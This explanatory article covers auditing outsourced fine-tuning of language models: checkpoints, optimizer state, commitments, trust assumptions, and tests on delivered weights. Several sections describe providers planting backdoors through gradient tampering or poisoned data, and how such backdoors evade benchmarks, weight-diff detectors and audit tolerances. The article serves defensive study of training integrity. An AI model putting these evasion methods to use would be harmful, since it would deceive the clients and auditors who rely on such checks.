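# Auditing outsourced model training after the fact: what a client can check and what must be trusted

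## What a client hands over and what comes back

Auditing outsourced training means checking, after a provider has trained a machine-learning model for a client, whether the training followed the agreed instructions. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well. Training needs expensive processors, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and many organisations pay a provider to do it instead of buying the machines. The client supplies data and instructions, and the provider runs the training on its own hardware. Clients often order fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

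Suppose an insurance company wants a model that drafts replies to claims. It picks an open-weight model, whose 8 billion parameters anyone can download, and sends the provider 800,000 sample letters with good replies and a page of settings. The settings specify batches of 32 examples, four passes through the data (epochs) and an update rule called AdamW. Training therefore takes 100,000 steps, each of which updates the parameters using one batch. The specification consists of these settings, the starting model, the order of the data, the code and the random seeds. Some days later the company receives a set of weights, a chart of a falling error rate and a bill. The company, or an auditor acting for it, wants to know whether the provider carried out those 100,000 steps as specified. A provider might depart from the specification to save money, to do harm or by mistake.

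### What fine-tuning services return in late 2026

If the insurer had chosen a closed model, it would not have received any weights. According to OpenAI's *Jobs* reference page, a finished job includes the tuned model's name, a seed, a count of billable tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and some result files. The client can query the model only through OpenAI's servers. Google's tuned Gemini checkpoints also arrive as endpoints, addresses to which the client can send questions, according to Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning*. Amazon's Bedrock service keeps customised models in storage that Amazon manages. OpenAI is also phasing out fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, even active customers can start no new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027, though their tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

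Clients can take more away when the model is open-weight. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service that writes the final weights into the client's storage and keeps at most ten checkpoints, one per epoch for runs shorter than ten epochs. The insurer would get four checkpoints, 25,000 steps apart. Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model* describes a service that lets clients download the full model or, if the provider used low-rank adaptation (LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone), just the add-on. Intermediate checkpoints are available too. But both companies list only weights, plus tokenizer and configuration files in Together AI's case, and these leave out some of the state that a training run carries from one step to the next. Tinker, a training service from the company Thinking Machines, saves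 the full state, but the download method in Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* works only for exported weights. A client can therefore resume from the full state on the service but cannot take it elsewhere.

Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) counts downloadable add-ons as a gain for reproducibility. They do help others use the same model, since anyone with the file can run it, but repeating the training that produced the file requires much more than the file itself.

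The client may also receive training logs. AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job* describes the table that Bedrock supplies, which has one row per step and lists the step number, epoch, training loss and perplexity. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the training data, and perplexity expresses much the same thing on another scale. Fireworks, whose managed fine-tuning service no longer takes new jobs, keeps that service's per-step records of loss and learning rate for only seven days. In the training interface it now offers instead, the client's own program handles data loading and the loss function, while Fireworks runs the model and the optimizer on its GPUs. A client working this way knows which batches it sent, but must trust the provider to have done the computation correctly.

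None of this material proves much about the training. The bill is the weakest evidence. Google Cloud calculates training tokens by multiplying the tokens in the dataset by the number of epochs, so the insurer could work out the figure before training began, and it would be the same if the provider skipped half the steps. The provider also writes the loss curve and could falsify it. In *REPLAYAUDIT*, which describes a system for auditing fine-tuning, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) planted a false loss of 1.567 at step 19 of a real run. Recomputing that step gave 1.317.

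The client paid for the weights and can at least test them. But a model that replies well to claims may still have been trained for 60,000 steps instead of 100,000, or on extra data that nobody ordered. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, written at Germany's federal office for information security, Berghoff (2020) argues that a trained network does not in general allow reliable conclusions about what happened during its training. This also hurts honest providers. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that a provider who did everything as contracted has no way to show it, least of all when it cannot release the weights.

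### One training step

To check a computation, an auditor has to know its inputs. Xia and colleagues write a training step as a function:

(state, batch) → next state

Within the step, the model makes predictions for the batch, and the software measures the loss. It then works out the gradient, which gives for every parameter the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved. The optimizer, here AdamW, turns the gradient into an update. The state has to include everything besides the batch that affects the outcome:

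- the parameters;
- the optimizer's own memory, including its step counter;
- the state of the random-number generator;
- the position in the learning-rate schedule (the learning rate scales the size of updates, and usually changes during a run);
- the position in the dataset, which determines the next batch.

The optimizer's memory is the item that people most easily overlook. The simplest rule, plain gradient descent, has none: it subtracts the gradient times the learning rate and forgets it. AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains, *m* for recent gradients and *v* for their squares. With gradient *g*, parameter *θ*, learning rate *η* and the customary constants 0.9 and 0.999, step number *t* computes

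m′ = 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v′ = 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

θ′ = θ − η · ( m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λθ )

Here m̂ = m′/(1 − 0.9ᵗ) and v̂ = v′/(1 − 0.999ᵗ) correct for the averages starting at zero, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of a slight pull on every parameter towards zero.

For example, a parameter at step 50,000 might be 0.5, with a gradient of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0002. For simplicity, λ is zero and ε is negligible. If the saved averages are m = 0.02 and v = 0.01, the parameter falls to 0.499944. If recent gradients had the opposite sign, so that m = −0.1 with the same v, it rises to 0.50016. An auditor who has only the weights must restart the averages and the step counter, and gets 0.4998. All three calculations use the same starting value, batch and learning rate. The auditor also can't work out the averages from the weights. Two snapshots one step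 apart would give only the ratio of m̂ to √v̂, and the insurer's snapshots are 25,000 steps apart.

The same fact matters when a training job crashes and has to restart. In Fireworks' *Saving and Loading*, one command restores the weights and optimizer state, while another restores the weights and resets the optimizer to zero. Predibase, another fine-tuning company, restores the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the random-number state when a client wants to continue exactly where a run left off. These pieces can also be stored in different places. With the ready-made training scripts in Fireworks' *Checkpoints and Resume*, the count of data already consumed is stored only in a file on the client's machine, and everything else is on the provider's.

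Berghoff defined a training step more narrowly, as a function of weights and batch, with an optional field in each checkpoint for anything else the step might need. AdamW requires that field to store two averages per parameter, so a full checkpoint holds three times as many numbers as the delivered model.

### Randomness and rounding

Even with a complete state, a second run can produce a different result, partly because training deliberately uses randomness. Training from scratch starts from random initial weights. Fine-tuning starts from published weights, though a LoRA add-on begins partly random. Software also shuffles the data. Many runs use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them. Some privacy methods add random noise to the gradients to obscure the influence of any single record.

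All these draws normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the same code, seed and position in the sequence can repeat the draws exactly, so good records are enough to make this kind of randomness reproducible. Whether the provider should be free to pick the seed is a separate question.

Rounding is harder. Computers store most training numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after each addition. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, a number has eight significant binary digits, and between 256 and 512 the format can represent only even numbers. Consider the sum of 256, 1 and 1:

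(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the first line, 257 falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers, so the standard rule rounds it down to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 257, which is again rounded down to 256. The second line adds the two small numbers first, and their sum is large enough not to be rounded away. Formats with more digits make the discrepancy smaller but don't eliminate it.

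A gradient contains sums of thousands or millions of terms. A GPU splits each sum among many small processors and then combines the partial results, in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and sometimes which processor finishes first. The order affects rounding, so two honest runs from the same seed can differ in the last digit of one gradient. The next step then starts from slightly different parameters, and over 100,000 steps the difference can grow large. Berghoff treats training as fully determined once the record holds the starting weights, settings, seeds and batch order, which is true only if the additions also happen in the same order. Software can enforce an order, but this slows training. Without it, an insurer that paid for a complete second run and got different weights could not conclude that the provider had cheated.

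### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

An auditor who relies on the provider's records needs some assurance that the provider has not changed them after creating them. The standard tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value, typically 256 bits. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share a hash.

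A hash lets a provider commit to a file without showing it. When the provider saves a checkpoint, it sends the client the checkpoint's hash. If the client later asks for the file, it hashes what it receives and compares the result with the earlier hash. If the data are easy to guess, such as a loss value with a few digits, the provider first attaches a long random number, called a salt. Otherwise the client could hash every plausible value until one matched.

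A run produces many records, and a Merkle tree, or hash tree, commits to all of them with one value. Take the insurer's four checkpoints, C1 to C4, with hashes h1 to h4. The provider hashes these in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

```
             root = H(h12, h34)
             /              \
    h12 = H(h1, h2)    h34 = H(h3, h4)
       /      \           /      \
      h1      h2         h3      h4
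      |       |          |       |
      C1      C2         C3      C4
```

The client stores only the root. Later it asks for C3. The provider sends C3 together with h4 and h12, and the client computes h3 from the file, h34 from h3 and h4, and the root from h12 and h34. If the result equals the stored root, C3 is the file the provider committed to. The client does not need to see C1, C2 or C4. The number of extra hashes grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, so a tree over all 100,000 steps of the insurer's run would need 17 per check, or 544 bytes.

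A commitment fixes a record but doesn't show that it is true, since a provider can commit to an invented checkpoint as easily as to a real one. Xia and colleagues note that a valid hash does not certify that anyone carried out the computation, so someone still has to redo the step to check it. Rounding causes trouble again, because a recomputed state that differs from the record in the last digit of one number has an entirely different hash. Comparing the hashes therefore shows that the states differ, but not by how much.

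### Planning the audit before training

Whether an auditor can use any of this depends on what the parties arranged before training began. The insurer's contract can require full checkpoints at set intervals, a list of which examples went into which batch, the seeds, and a Merkle root delivered before the provider learns which steps the auditor will recompute. The provider has to produce most of this during training, but doing so isn't usual practice. For example, the scripts in Fireworks' documentation don't save resumable checkpoints by default.

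If the insurer becomes suspicious only after delivery, it has much less evidence to work with. It can query the model and, unless the model is closed, compare its weights with those of the base model. It can ask the provider for old files, but unless the provider committed to them earlier, it could have fabricated them to fit the request. The insurer can also retrain the model from the start at full price, but the weights might not match even if the provider was honest.

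## What counts as faithful training

Whether the provider carried out the insurer's 100,000 steps as specified is really several questions, and they need different evidence. A provider could use every letter and get the learning rate wrong, or follow every instruction and then deliver the wrong file. An audit may test any of six claims:

- Effort: the provider spent at least as much computation as an honest run needs.
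- Stated data: every example in the specification went into training, as often as specified.
- No other data: nothing else went in.
- Steps: the run began from the specified starting state, and every step followed the specification.
- Delivery: the delivered weights are the ones at the end of that run.
- Behaviour: the model does what the client wants and nothing the client would object to.

### Which claims imply which

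The steps claim is the broadest. The specification fixes every batch, so a run that followed it throughout used all the stated data and no other data. An extra update on somebody else's letters would be a step outside the specification. But a run can use exactly the stated letters and still depart from the specification, for example by training at ten times the specified learning rate.

A provider can break either data claim without breaking the other. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud) uses "data subtraction" for leaving out part of the declared dataset and "data addition" for secretly training on extra data. A provider that drops 10,000 letters and adds 10,000 others breaks both claims, even though the number of examples still matches the declared number.

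A provider that carried out the claimed training steps usually also spent the claimed computation. Choi and colleagues reason that proving which data went into a model also proves the work, since the size of the dataset determines how much computation training takes. That assumes the provider had no way to get the same results with less computation. Spending the computation, however, doesn't show that the provider followed the claimed steps. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a scheme for showing that someone trained a model, requires both that the provider spent the computation and that the steps are correct. But the paper counts a forgery as dishonest only if the forgery takes less computation than the original training, which leaves out a provider who spends the full amount on the wrong data.

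A flawless record is useful only if the delivered weights come from the run it describes. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a run as a signed chain of entries. It bounds two failures separately: the record contains *k* or more wrong steps, or every step is right but the delivered weights do not appear in the record. The insurer also needs to know that the delivered weights are the final ones, since an honest record of 100,000 steps also contains the weights after step 60,000. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system that audits training by comparing gradients, requires the first state in the record to match the agreed starting model and the last to match the delivered one. If the job trains only some of the parameters, the auditor also checks that the rest have not changed.

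Even if the other five claims are all true, the model may not behave well. A faithful provider will deliver a bad model if the sample letters contain bad replies or the insurer picked a learning rate that ruins the model. Good behaviour doesn't imply any of the other claims either, since 60,000 steps may work about as well as 100,000. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, similarly found that one property didn't imply another in agents trained on small control tasks. The rules extracted from different agents overlapped substantially (0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical), but in new situations the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, no better than chance.

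Terminology in this field can hide the difference between proving how a model was trained and proving how well it scores. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a "proof of training" for language models, but the provider proves only that a committed set of weights reaches a stated score on given texts. The proof does not cover the steps that produced those weights.

### Kinds of deviation

| Deviation | Example in the insurer's run | Claims it breaks |
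|---|---|---|
| Skipped steps | 60,000 steps instead of 100,000 | effort, stated data, steps |
| Smaller batches | 16 letters per step instead of 32 | effort, stated data, steps |
| Cheaper base model | training starts from a compressed copy of the agreed model | effort, steps |
| Lower precision | 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit | effort, steps |
| Altered data | reworded replies or extra letters | one or both data claims, steps |
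| Altered updates | a different learning rate, or a small push added to the gradients | steps |
| Edits after training | somebody changes the weights after step 100,000 | delivery |

The table gives typical cases, and a deviation can break fewer claims than its row lists. For instance, when Xia and colleagues tested skipped updates, their simulated provider computed the gradient but didn't apply it, which breaks the steps claim and saves almost nothing.

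A provider who wants to save money will mostly choose from the first four rows, and must deviate often to save much, since skipping 1% of the steps saves about 1% of the computing cost. A provider who wants to steer the model, say by planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger that produces behaviour of the provider's choosing), may need to change only a few steps, and may well use more computation than an honest provider would. Su and colleagues built an attack of this type, which adds a chosen direction to the gradients while trying to stay within the audit's tolerance. It can change targeted predictions while leaving the overall benchmark score nearly the same, so a client who only runs benchmarks would not notice it.

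Any deviation in the table can result from an honest mistake. For example, an engineer may restart a crashed job from the weights alone, which resets AdamW's running averages, or a faulty chip may return wrong numbers. These still count as deviations because the client receives a different model from the one it ordered, but the threat of a fine does little to prevent mistakes that the provider has not noticed.

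### Hard cases

Suppose two insurers order the same training run on the same public dataset. The provider trains once, then sells the second insurer a copy of the record and the weights. Every recorded step is correct, and so are the delivered weights. Only the effort claim is false, because the provider did no work for the second order. Xia and colleagues therefore state that a passed audit does not establish how much computation the provider spent. The second insurer has perhaps overpaid, but it has the model it wanted. Effort matters more in the ownership disputes that Jia and colleagues had in mind, where doing the work entitles someone to the model.

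Identical weights can also come from different data. Each training step uses the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. A provider that trained on a letter it had no right to use could look for a batch without that letter that gives almost the same update, and record that batch instead. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, and conclude that even a full record of the weights during training cannot formally prove that a given example was absent. In the simplest case, two customers sent identically worded letters, and the update is the same whichever letter the provider used.

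*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) disputes how much this matters. It finds that existing attacks do not match the gradients closely enough, so a verifier who recomputes the step can easily detect them. Infinitely many batches may share a gradient if examples can contain any real numbers, but the forger has to find one made of admissible examples. This is a good answer to the known attacks, but it doesn't prove that better ones are impossible. It also depends on a strict comparison, because an auditor who tolerates some rounding error must tolerate the same error from a forged batch. Either way, claims about the data have to be about the training run, because an auditor cannot settle them from the weights alone.

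Poisoned data are a harder problem, because the provider may do nothing wrong. Poisoning means planting examples that teach a model a hidden behaviour. Suppose 300 of the insurer's 800,000 letters mention a garden wall in the same odd phrase, and the sample reply to each one approves the claim. The model may learn to approve any claim that contains the phrase. If the letters were already in the dataset when the insurer committed to it, the provider trains on them as instructed and the training passes the audit. Xia and colleagues included this case as a control in a large simulation, and their audit detected it 0% of the time. Checking more steps would not help, because an auditor who replayed all 100,000 would find every one correct.

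An audit of whether the provider followed instructions should pass such a run. But that gives the client little assurance if the provider also prepared the data. A client might send raw letters and ask the provider to clean them and select the examples. The provider could then plant the phrase before anyone commits to a dataset, and so steer the model without deviating from the training procedure. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proposes certificates of how well a model generalises beyond its training data, excludes from its threat model attacks in which the provider freely chooses or forges the committed dataset.

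The client's remedy is to inspect the data. An audited run makes the inspection more useful because it ties the model to one fixed dataset, so whoever searches that dataset knows the model was trained on it. The client can do some of this inspection without seeing the data. In the system described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the provider first proves that it trained the model on a committed dataset, then proves the result of any function of the data and weights that the client asks for. But a function that counts suspicious phrases only finds the phrases that someone thought to include.

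A provider might also train twenty times with different random seeds, each time faithfully, and deliver the run it likes best. The definition in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) treats the randomness as an input, covered by a commitment along with the data and the model. An auditor can then confirm that the model came from that randomness, but not how the provider chose it. Using a different seed from the one in the specification violates the steps claim, but if the specification doesn't name a seed, choosing among the runs violates none of the six claims.

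An honest provider may use a different type of GPU from the auditor's and get slightly different numbers. Su and colleagues allow for this by defining honest training as the set of all runs that follow the published task on supported hardware. Liu and Sharma instead count a step as valid only if its output equals that of one fixed function. Taken literally, this makes the hardware part of the specification, and an honest run on another chip could be invalid at almost every step. The set definition is less likely to reject honest runs, but an auditor using it cannot distinguish a small enough deliberate change from rounding. Su and colleagues accept this and aim to catch only deviations that produce unusually large differences in the gradients. The specification should also state the numerical precision, because their definition allows a different chip but not undeclared 8-bit arithmetic.

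### Completeness and soundness

An audit can fail an honest provider or pass a dishonest one. Two probabilities, δ₁ and δ₂, limit these errors:

completeness: Pr(audit passes, if the claim is true) ≥ 1 − δ₁

soundness: Pr(audit passes, if the claim is false) ≤ δ₂

Completeness assumes that the provider also kept the records the audit requires. Soundness must hold for every cheating strategy the audit is meant to cover, including strategies designed with knowledge of the audit. The share of passing runs that are dishonest depends on how often providers cheat as well as on δ₂, so a δ₂ of 5% does not mean that 5% of passing runs are dishonest.

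| Claim | Must pass | Must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | a provider who did the full computation | a provider who spent less |
| Stated data | a run on all the listed examples | a run that left out more than a set share |
| No other data | a run on the listed examples only | a run that added more than a set amount |
| Steps | a run that followed the specification on permitted hardware | a run with at least *k* wrong steps |
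| Delivery | the last weights in the record | any other weights |
| Behaviour | a model that meets a set target on the client's own cases | a model that misses it |

The thresholds exist because efficient audits miss small deviations. Choi and colleagues require both error rates to be far below one half, but they concede that an efficient audit will almost certainly miss a change to a few examples. In Liu and Sharma's system, an honest run always passes, and the limit on successful cheating depends on *k*. Cryptographic proofs are meant to meet a stricter standard. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) states that its check rejects the run, except with negligible probability, if the provider swaps in an inadmissible example, skips or reorders updates, changes the settings or breaks a data quota.

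Clients should check which dataset a soundness statement refers to. *ZKBoost* (2026), which concerns models built from decision trees, defines soundness to mean that anyone who produces a valid proof knows some dataset from which the training algorithm produces the model. That dataset may not be the insurer's, so the proof has to refer to a commitment that the insurer has checked against its letters.

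Completeness falls as an audit checks more of the run, because each check is another chance to reject honest work. Su and colleagues tested their tolerance on 3,000 honest steps per workload, and in the worst case it wrongly rejected 13 of them (0.433%). Their protocol withholds the provider's pay if even one sample is rejected. By their formula, an auditor who drew 100 of those 3,000 steps at random would pick at least one of the 13 about 36% of the time. In deployment they use a tolerance three times as wide, which reduces false alarms but leaves more room for cheating.

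A guarantee can cover a model's behaviour without covering how it was trained. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026), soundness limits the chance that a verifier accepts a result that is bad for the verifier's own data distribution. The completeness proof assumes that the prover's data come from the same distribution, so an honest provider whose data come from a different one isn't guaranteed to pass.

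### Trust assumptions

Every audit method takes some things on trust. The assumptions have numbers here because different methods need different ones.

- T1, binding hashes: nobody can find two records with the same hash, or break the signatures and proof systems that a method uses. The commitment itself must also be out of the provider's reach, for example in the client's hands or on a public blockchain.
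- T2, unpredictable audit choices: the provider cannot know which steps the auditor will check until it has committed to its records.
- T3, records kept and disclosed: the provider stores the checkpoints and batches and opens them on request. A missing record has to count as a failure, or a cheating provider could simply lose the incriminating ones. The auditor usually sees the client's data and the model.
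- T4, honest checking, in one of three forms. T4a: the single auditor is honest. T4b: most members of a committee are honest. T4c: at least one of several parties who redo the work is honest and can show where the others went wrong.
- T5, honestly set tolerances: whoever decides how much difference counts as rounding error does so fairly, and before the run.
- T6, matching hardware: the auditor has the same type of processor and the same software as the provider.
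- T7, a trustworthy chip maker: the isolated area inside the processor works as its maker attests, and nobody has extracted its keys. Liu and Sharma's practical version makes a comparable assumption about software, namely that the provider cannot forge or modify a deliberately obscured program running on its own machine.
- T8, a provider deterred by fines: the provider cares about money, and someone can actually collect the fine.

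T8 can greatly reduce the work an audit requires. *SEDULity* (2025) assumes that a provider who earns less by cheating will train honestly. Under this assumption and some milder ones, *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) shows that the number of stages checked needs to grow only logarithmically with the number in the run.

The fine has to be large if detection is unlikely. In the simplest model, which Xia and colleagues use, a provider caught with probability *p* loses money on average only if the fine exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p* times the gain from cheating. At a 5% chance of detection that is 19 times the gain. Su and colleagues also count the fee that a rejected provider forfeits, the rate *f* at which honest providers fail, and any private value *V* that the provider gets from an undetected deviation:

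fine > (costs saved + (1 − *p*) · *V*) / (*p* − *f*) − fee

If the fee is $10,000, the chance of detection is 20% and the false rejection rate is 0.5%, a fine of about $10,500 is enough to deter a provider that would save $4,000 by skipping steps and gain nothing else. If the provider trains in full but plants a backdoor worth $100,000 to somebody, the fine has to exceed $400,000. The insurer can estimate the savings from skipped steps, but it has no good way to find out what a backdoor is worth to someone else.

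## What the delivered model alone can show

If the insurer arranged nothing with the provider beyond delivery, it has the final weights, its own letters and perhaps the four checkpoints, one per epoch. It can run tests on its own machines, and most of them need no committee, no fines and little cooperation from the provider. These tests are good at showing that the provider did some training on the insurer's letters, but much worse at showing how much training it did or that it did nothing else.

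### Benchmarks

The obvious test is to score the model on letters the provider never saw. This will catch a provider that returned the base model unchanged or a broken model, but small deliberate changes barely affect the score.

Su and colleagues measured this by training models for 10,000 steps with and without an attacker who slightly altered the gradients. The attacker chose 10 test cases and, for each one, tampered with 100 randomly selected steps to make the model give a particular wrong answer. All 10 attempts succeeded on both ResNet-152, an image classifier, and Qwen3-4B, a language model. ResNet's top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its first guess is right, fell from 93.14% to 93.06%. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is eight images, and chance alone would typically move the score by about three times as much. Qwen's accuracy at predicting the next token rose slightly.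 The insurer couldn't even make these comparisons, since it has no untampered model.

### Comparing the weights with the base model

When the base model is public, the insurer can subtract its weights from the delivered ones. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) measures the size of the change in a weight matrix relative to the original:

ρ = ‖W_delivered − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If ρ is zero for every matrix, the provider returned the base model. A positive ρ doesn't prove that the provider trained the model, because adding random noise would also produce one. The number of independent directions in which each matrix changed is more informative. A LoRA add-on of rank 32 can change a matrix in at most 32 such directions, so an insurer that paid for full fine-tuning can usually tell if it got LoRA instead, although rounding makes the count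 slightly inexact.

The difference can also hint at what the model learned. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) identifies the directions in which each layer's weights changed most and monitors for inputs that activate them unusually strongly. Across nine sets of backdoored models, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the replies to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless prompts. The insurer could run this monitor while the model is in use, but it can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

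Other methods look for the backdoor in advance. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both models on ordinary text and lists the words that fine-tuning made more likely. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares this approach with several others on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The best method translates the main directions of weight change into ranked lists of words, and in 11 of 12 settings a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to read the lists and guess which entries were suspicious.

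They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so in those cases the methods had picked up the fine-tuning, not the backdoor. Each method also failed against at least one of two evasions available to a provider. Training the model to match the base on ordinary prompts hides the backdoor from comparisons of outputs, and reordering the model's hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, hides it from comparisons of weights.

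*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, without running the suspect model. It scores how strongly the weight change acts on each word fragment in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with those from a handful of clean fine-tunes. After this adjustment, the top-ranked fragment was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, the models tested had well under a billion parameters, and the insurer's has 8 billion.

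### Markers in the client's own data

The insurer can get better evidence about its data if it prepares the data before sending them. Zhang, Pal and colleagues, in *vTune*, have the client plant a harmless backdoor of its own. The procedure has four steps:

1. The client copies a small sample of its examples, about 0.5% of the dataset.
2. It adds a trigger phrase to the end of each copied prompt and a signature phrase to the start of each reply. A language model writes both phrases to suit the dataset, with enough randomness to make the signature hard to guess.
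3. It shuffles the copies into the dataset and sends everything to the provider.
4. After delivery it sends the model ten of the marked prompts and counts the replies that contain the signature.

The pass mark in the researchers' experiments was 10%, so one signature in ten replies is enough. They tested seven datasets and estimated that the chance of passing by guessing the signature was less than 10⁻³³ on each. With honest training, at least 60% of the markers worked in 13 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama 2 7B on Japanese news summaries, at 36%. If each query had that chance of success, an honest provider would fail a ten-query test about 1.2% of the time. Every marker also worked on two closed models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

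A pass shows that the provider trained on some of the marked data, but not how much. Zhang, Pal and colleagues calculate that, with 50 markers in a dataset of 10,000 examples and a stricter pass mark of 50%, a provider would need to train on about half the data for an even chance of passing. This calculation assumes that the model learns each marker separately, but all the markers share one trigger and one signature. In their experiment with 10,000 recipes, 50 markers were enough to teach the model the response completely. The insurer would add 4,000 markers to its 800,000 letters. A provider that trained on 10,000 examples picked at random, little more than 1% of the data, would get about 50 markers and could probably pass.

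The insurer could make this harder by using many triggers, each in only a few letters, so that a provider who skipped half the data would miss some. But the triggers can't be too rare, because markers that appeared only once or twice in the dataset never worked.

A provider might also find the markers and train on little else. When asked to look for suspicious patterns, GPT-4o found the markers in only one of eleven trials. Searching for repeated phrases worked better. In two of five datasets, a provider that ranked ten-word phrases by frequency would have reached a marked example after collecting 0.5% of the data. The researchers consider this attack unreliable because the provider does not know how long the phrases are, but trying several lengths takes little extra work. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a related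 scheme under the explicit assumption that the provider does not try to defeat the marks.

Zhang, Pal and colleagues also concede that their test can't show how many passes the provider made through the data or whether it used LoRA. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample replies. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) adapts the trigger and signature to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers.

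### Tests for particular examples

Suppose the insurer did not plant any markers and wants to know whether the provider trained on one particular letter. A membership inference test looks for signs of this, such as an unusually low loss on the letter. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point out that to judge what is unusual, the auditor would need to know how the model would have behaved without that letter. That would require retraining, with full knowledge of the data and procedure. Without retraining, nobody can put a limit on the rate of false accusations. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests also tend to flag close neighbours of training examples. This would be a serious problem for the insurer, because claims letters resemble one another.

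Randomness chosen by the client solves the first problem. Before sending a letter, the insurer can insert a reference number drawn at random from a large set of possible numbers. Later it measures the model's loss on the letter with each possible number and ranks the results. If the provider never trained on the letter, the model has no reason to favour the true number, so

Pr(the true number ranks among the first *k*) ≤ *k* / (how many numbers were possible)

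With 1,000 possible numbers, a true number in first place has at most a 0.1% chance of being a coincidence.

The insurer could apply the same idea to whole letters. It would hold back 1,000 letters chosen at random and later compare the model's loss on them with its loss on the letters it sent. Since only chance decided which letters the provider received, a large gap would be sound evidence that the provider trained on letters it received. The gap would not show that the provider used every letter, or used each one four times.

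### Convergence checks

A provider that stops early may leave a model that is still improving. Dong, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *VeriDL*, test for this by asking whether one more round of training would still reduce the error. The client signs its dataset before handing it over. After training, the provider reports the model's error *E*₁ and the error *E*₂ after one further round, with a cryptographic proof that it computed both from the signed data. The auditor, who never sees the data, checks the proof and accepts the model if

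|*E*₁ − *E*₂| ≤ θ

where θ is a small threshold fixed in advance. The system caught all the wrong errors that the researchers introduced by corrupting 1% of the neurons. They tested only small, fully connected networks with at most about a million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the insurer's model has.

Convergence is a weaker property than the one Dong and colleagues set out to verify, which is that the delivered model matches one trained locally. Many different sets of weights have a nearly stable error, including ones that a provider reached from another starting model. The check also fits the insurer's order poorly, because the insurer asked for 100,000 steps rather than convergence, and an honestly trained model might still be improving when training ends. If the learning rate has fallen almost to zero, one more round will change the model very little, however good or bad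 it is.

### Memorization tests on checkpoints

Checkpoints from during the run allow a finer test, because models remember recent training data best. The 2023 method of Choi and colleagues, which they call proof-of-training-data, uses this to check whether the provider trained on the stated data between one checkpoint and the next. For a training example *d* and a checkpoint with weights *W*, they define a memorization score:

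M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

Held-out examples are ones that the provider was not supposed to train on. If their average loss is 3.00 and the loss on *d* is 2.95, the score is 0.05. Subtracting the average helps to separate memory of *d* from general improvement. The auditor then calculates how much the score jumped between neighbouring checkpoints:

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

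If the provider used *d* in segment *i* of the run, between checkpoints *i* − 1 and *i*, the jump should usually be large there. Choi and colleagues tested this on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of an 18,000-step run. The average score for each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of models with a published data order, and was clearer in the larger models. It seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

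The jumps also give a limit on how much data the provider skipped. The auditor finds the value below which 10% of the held-out examples fall. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If the provider skipped a fraction κ of a segment, then at least 10% × κ of the segment's claimed examples should be below the line, and therefore

κ ≤ (share of claimed examples below the line) / 10%

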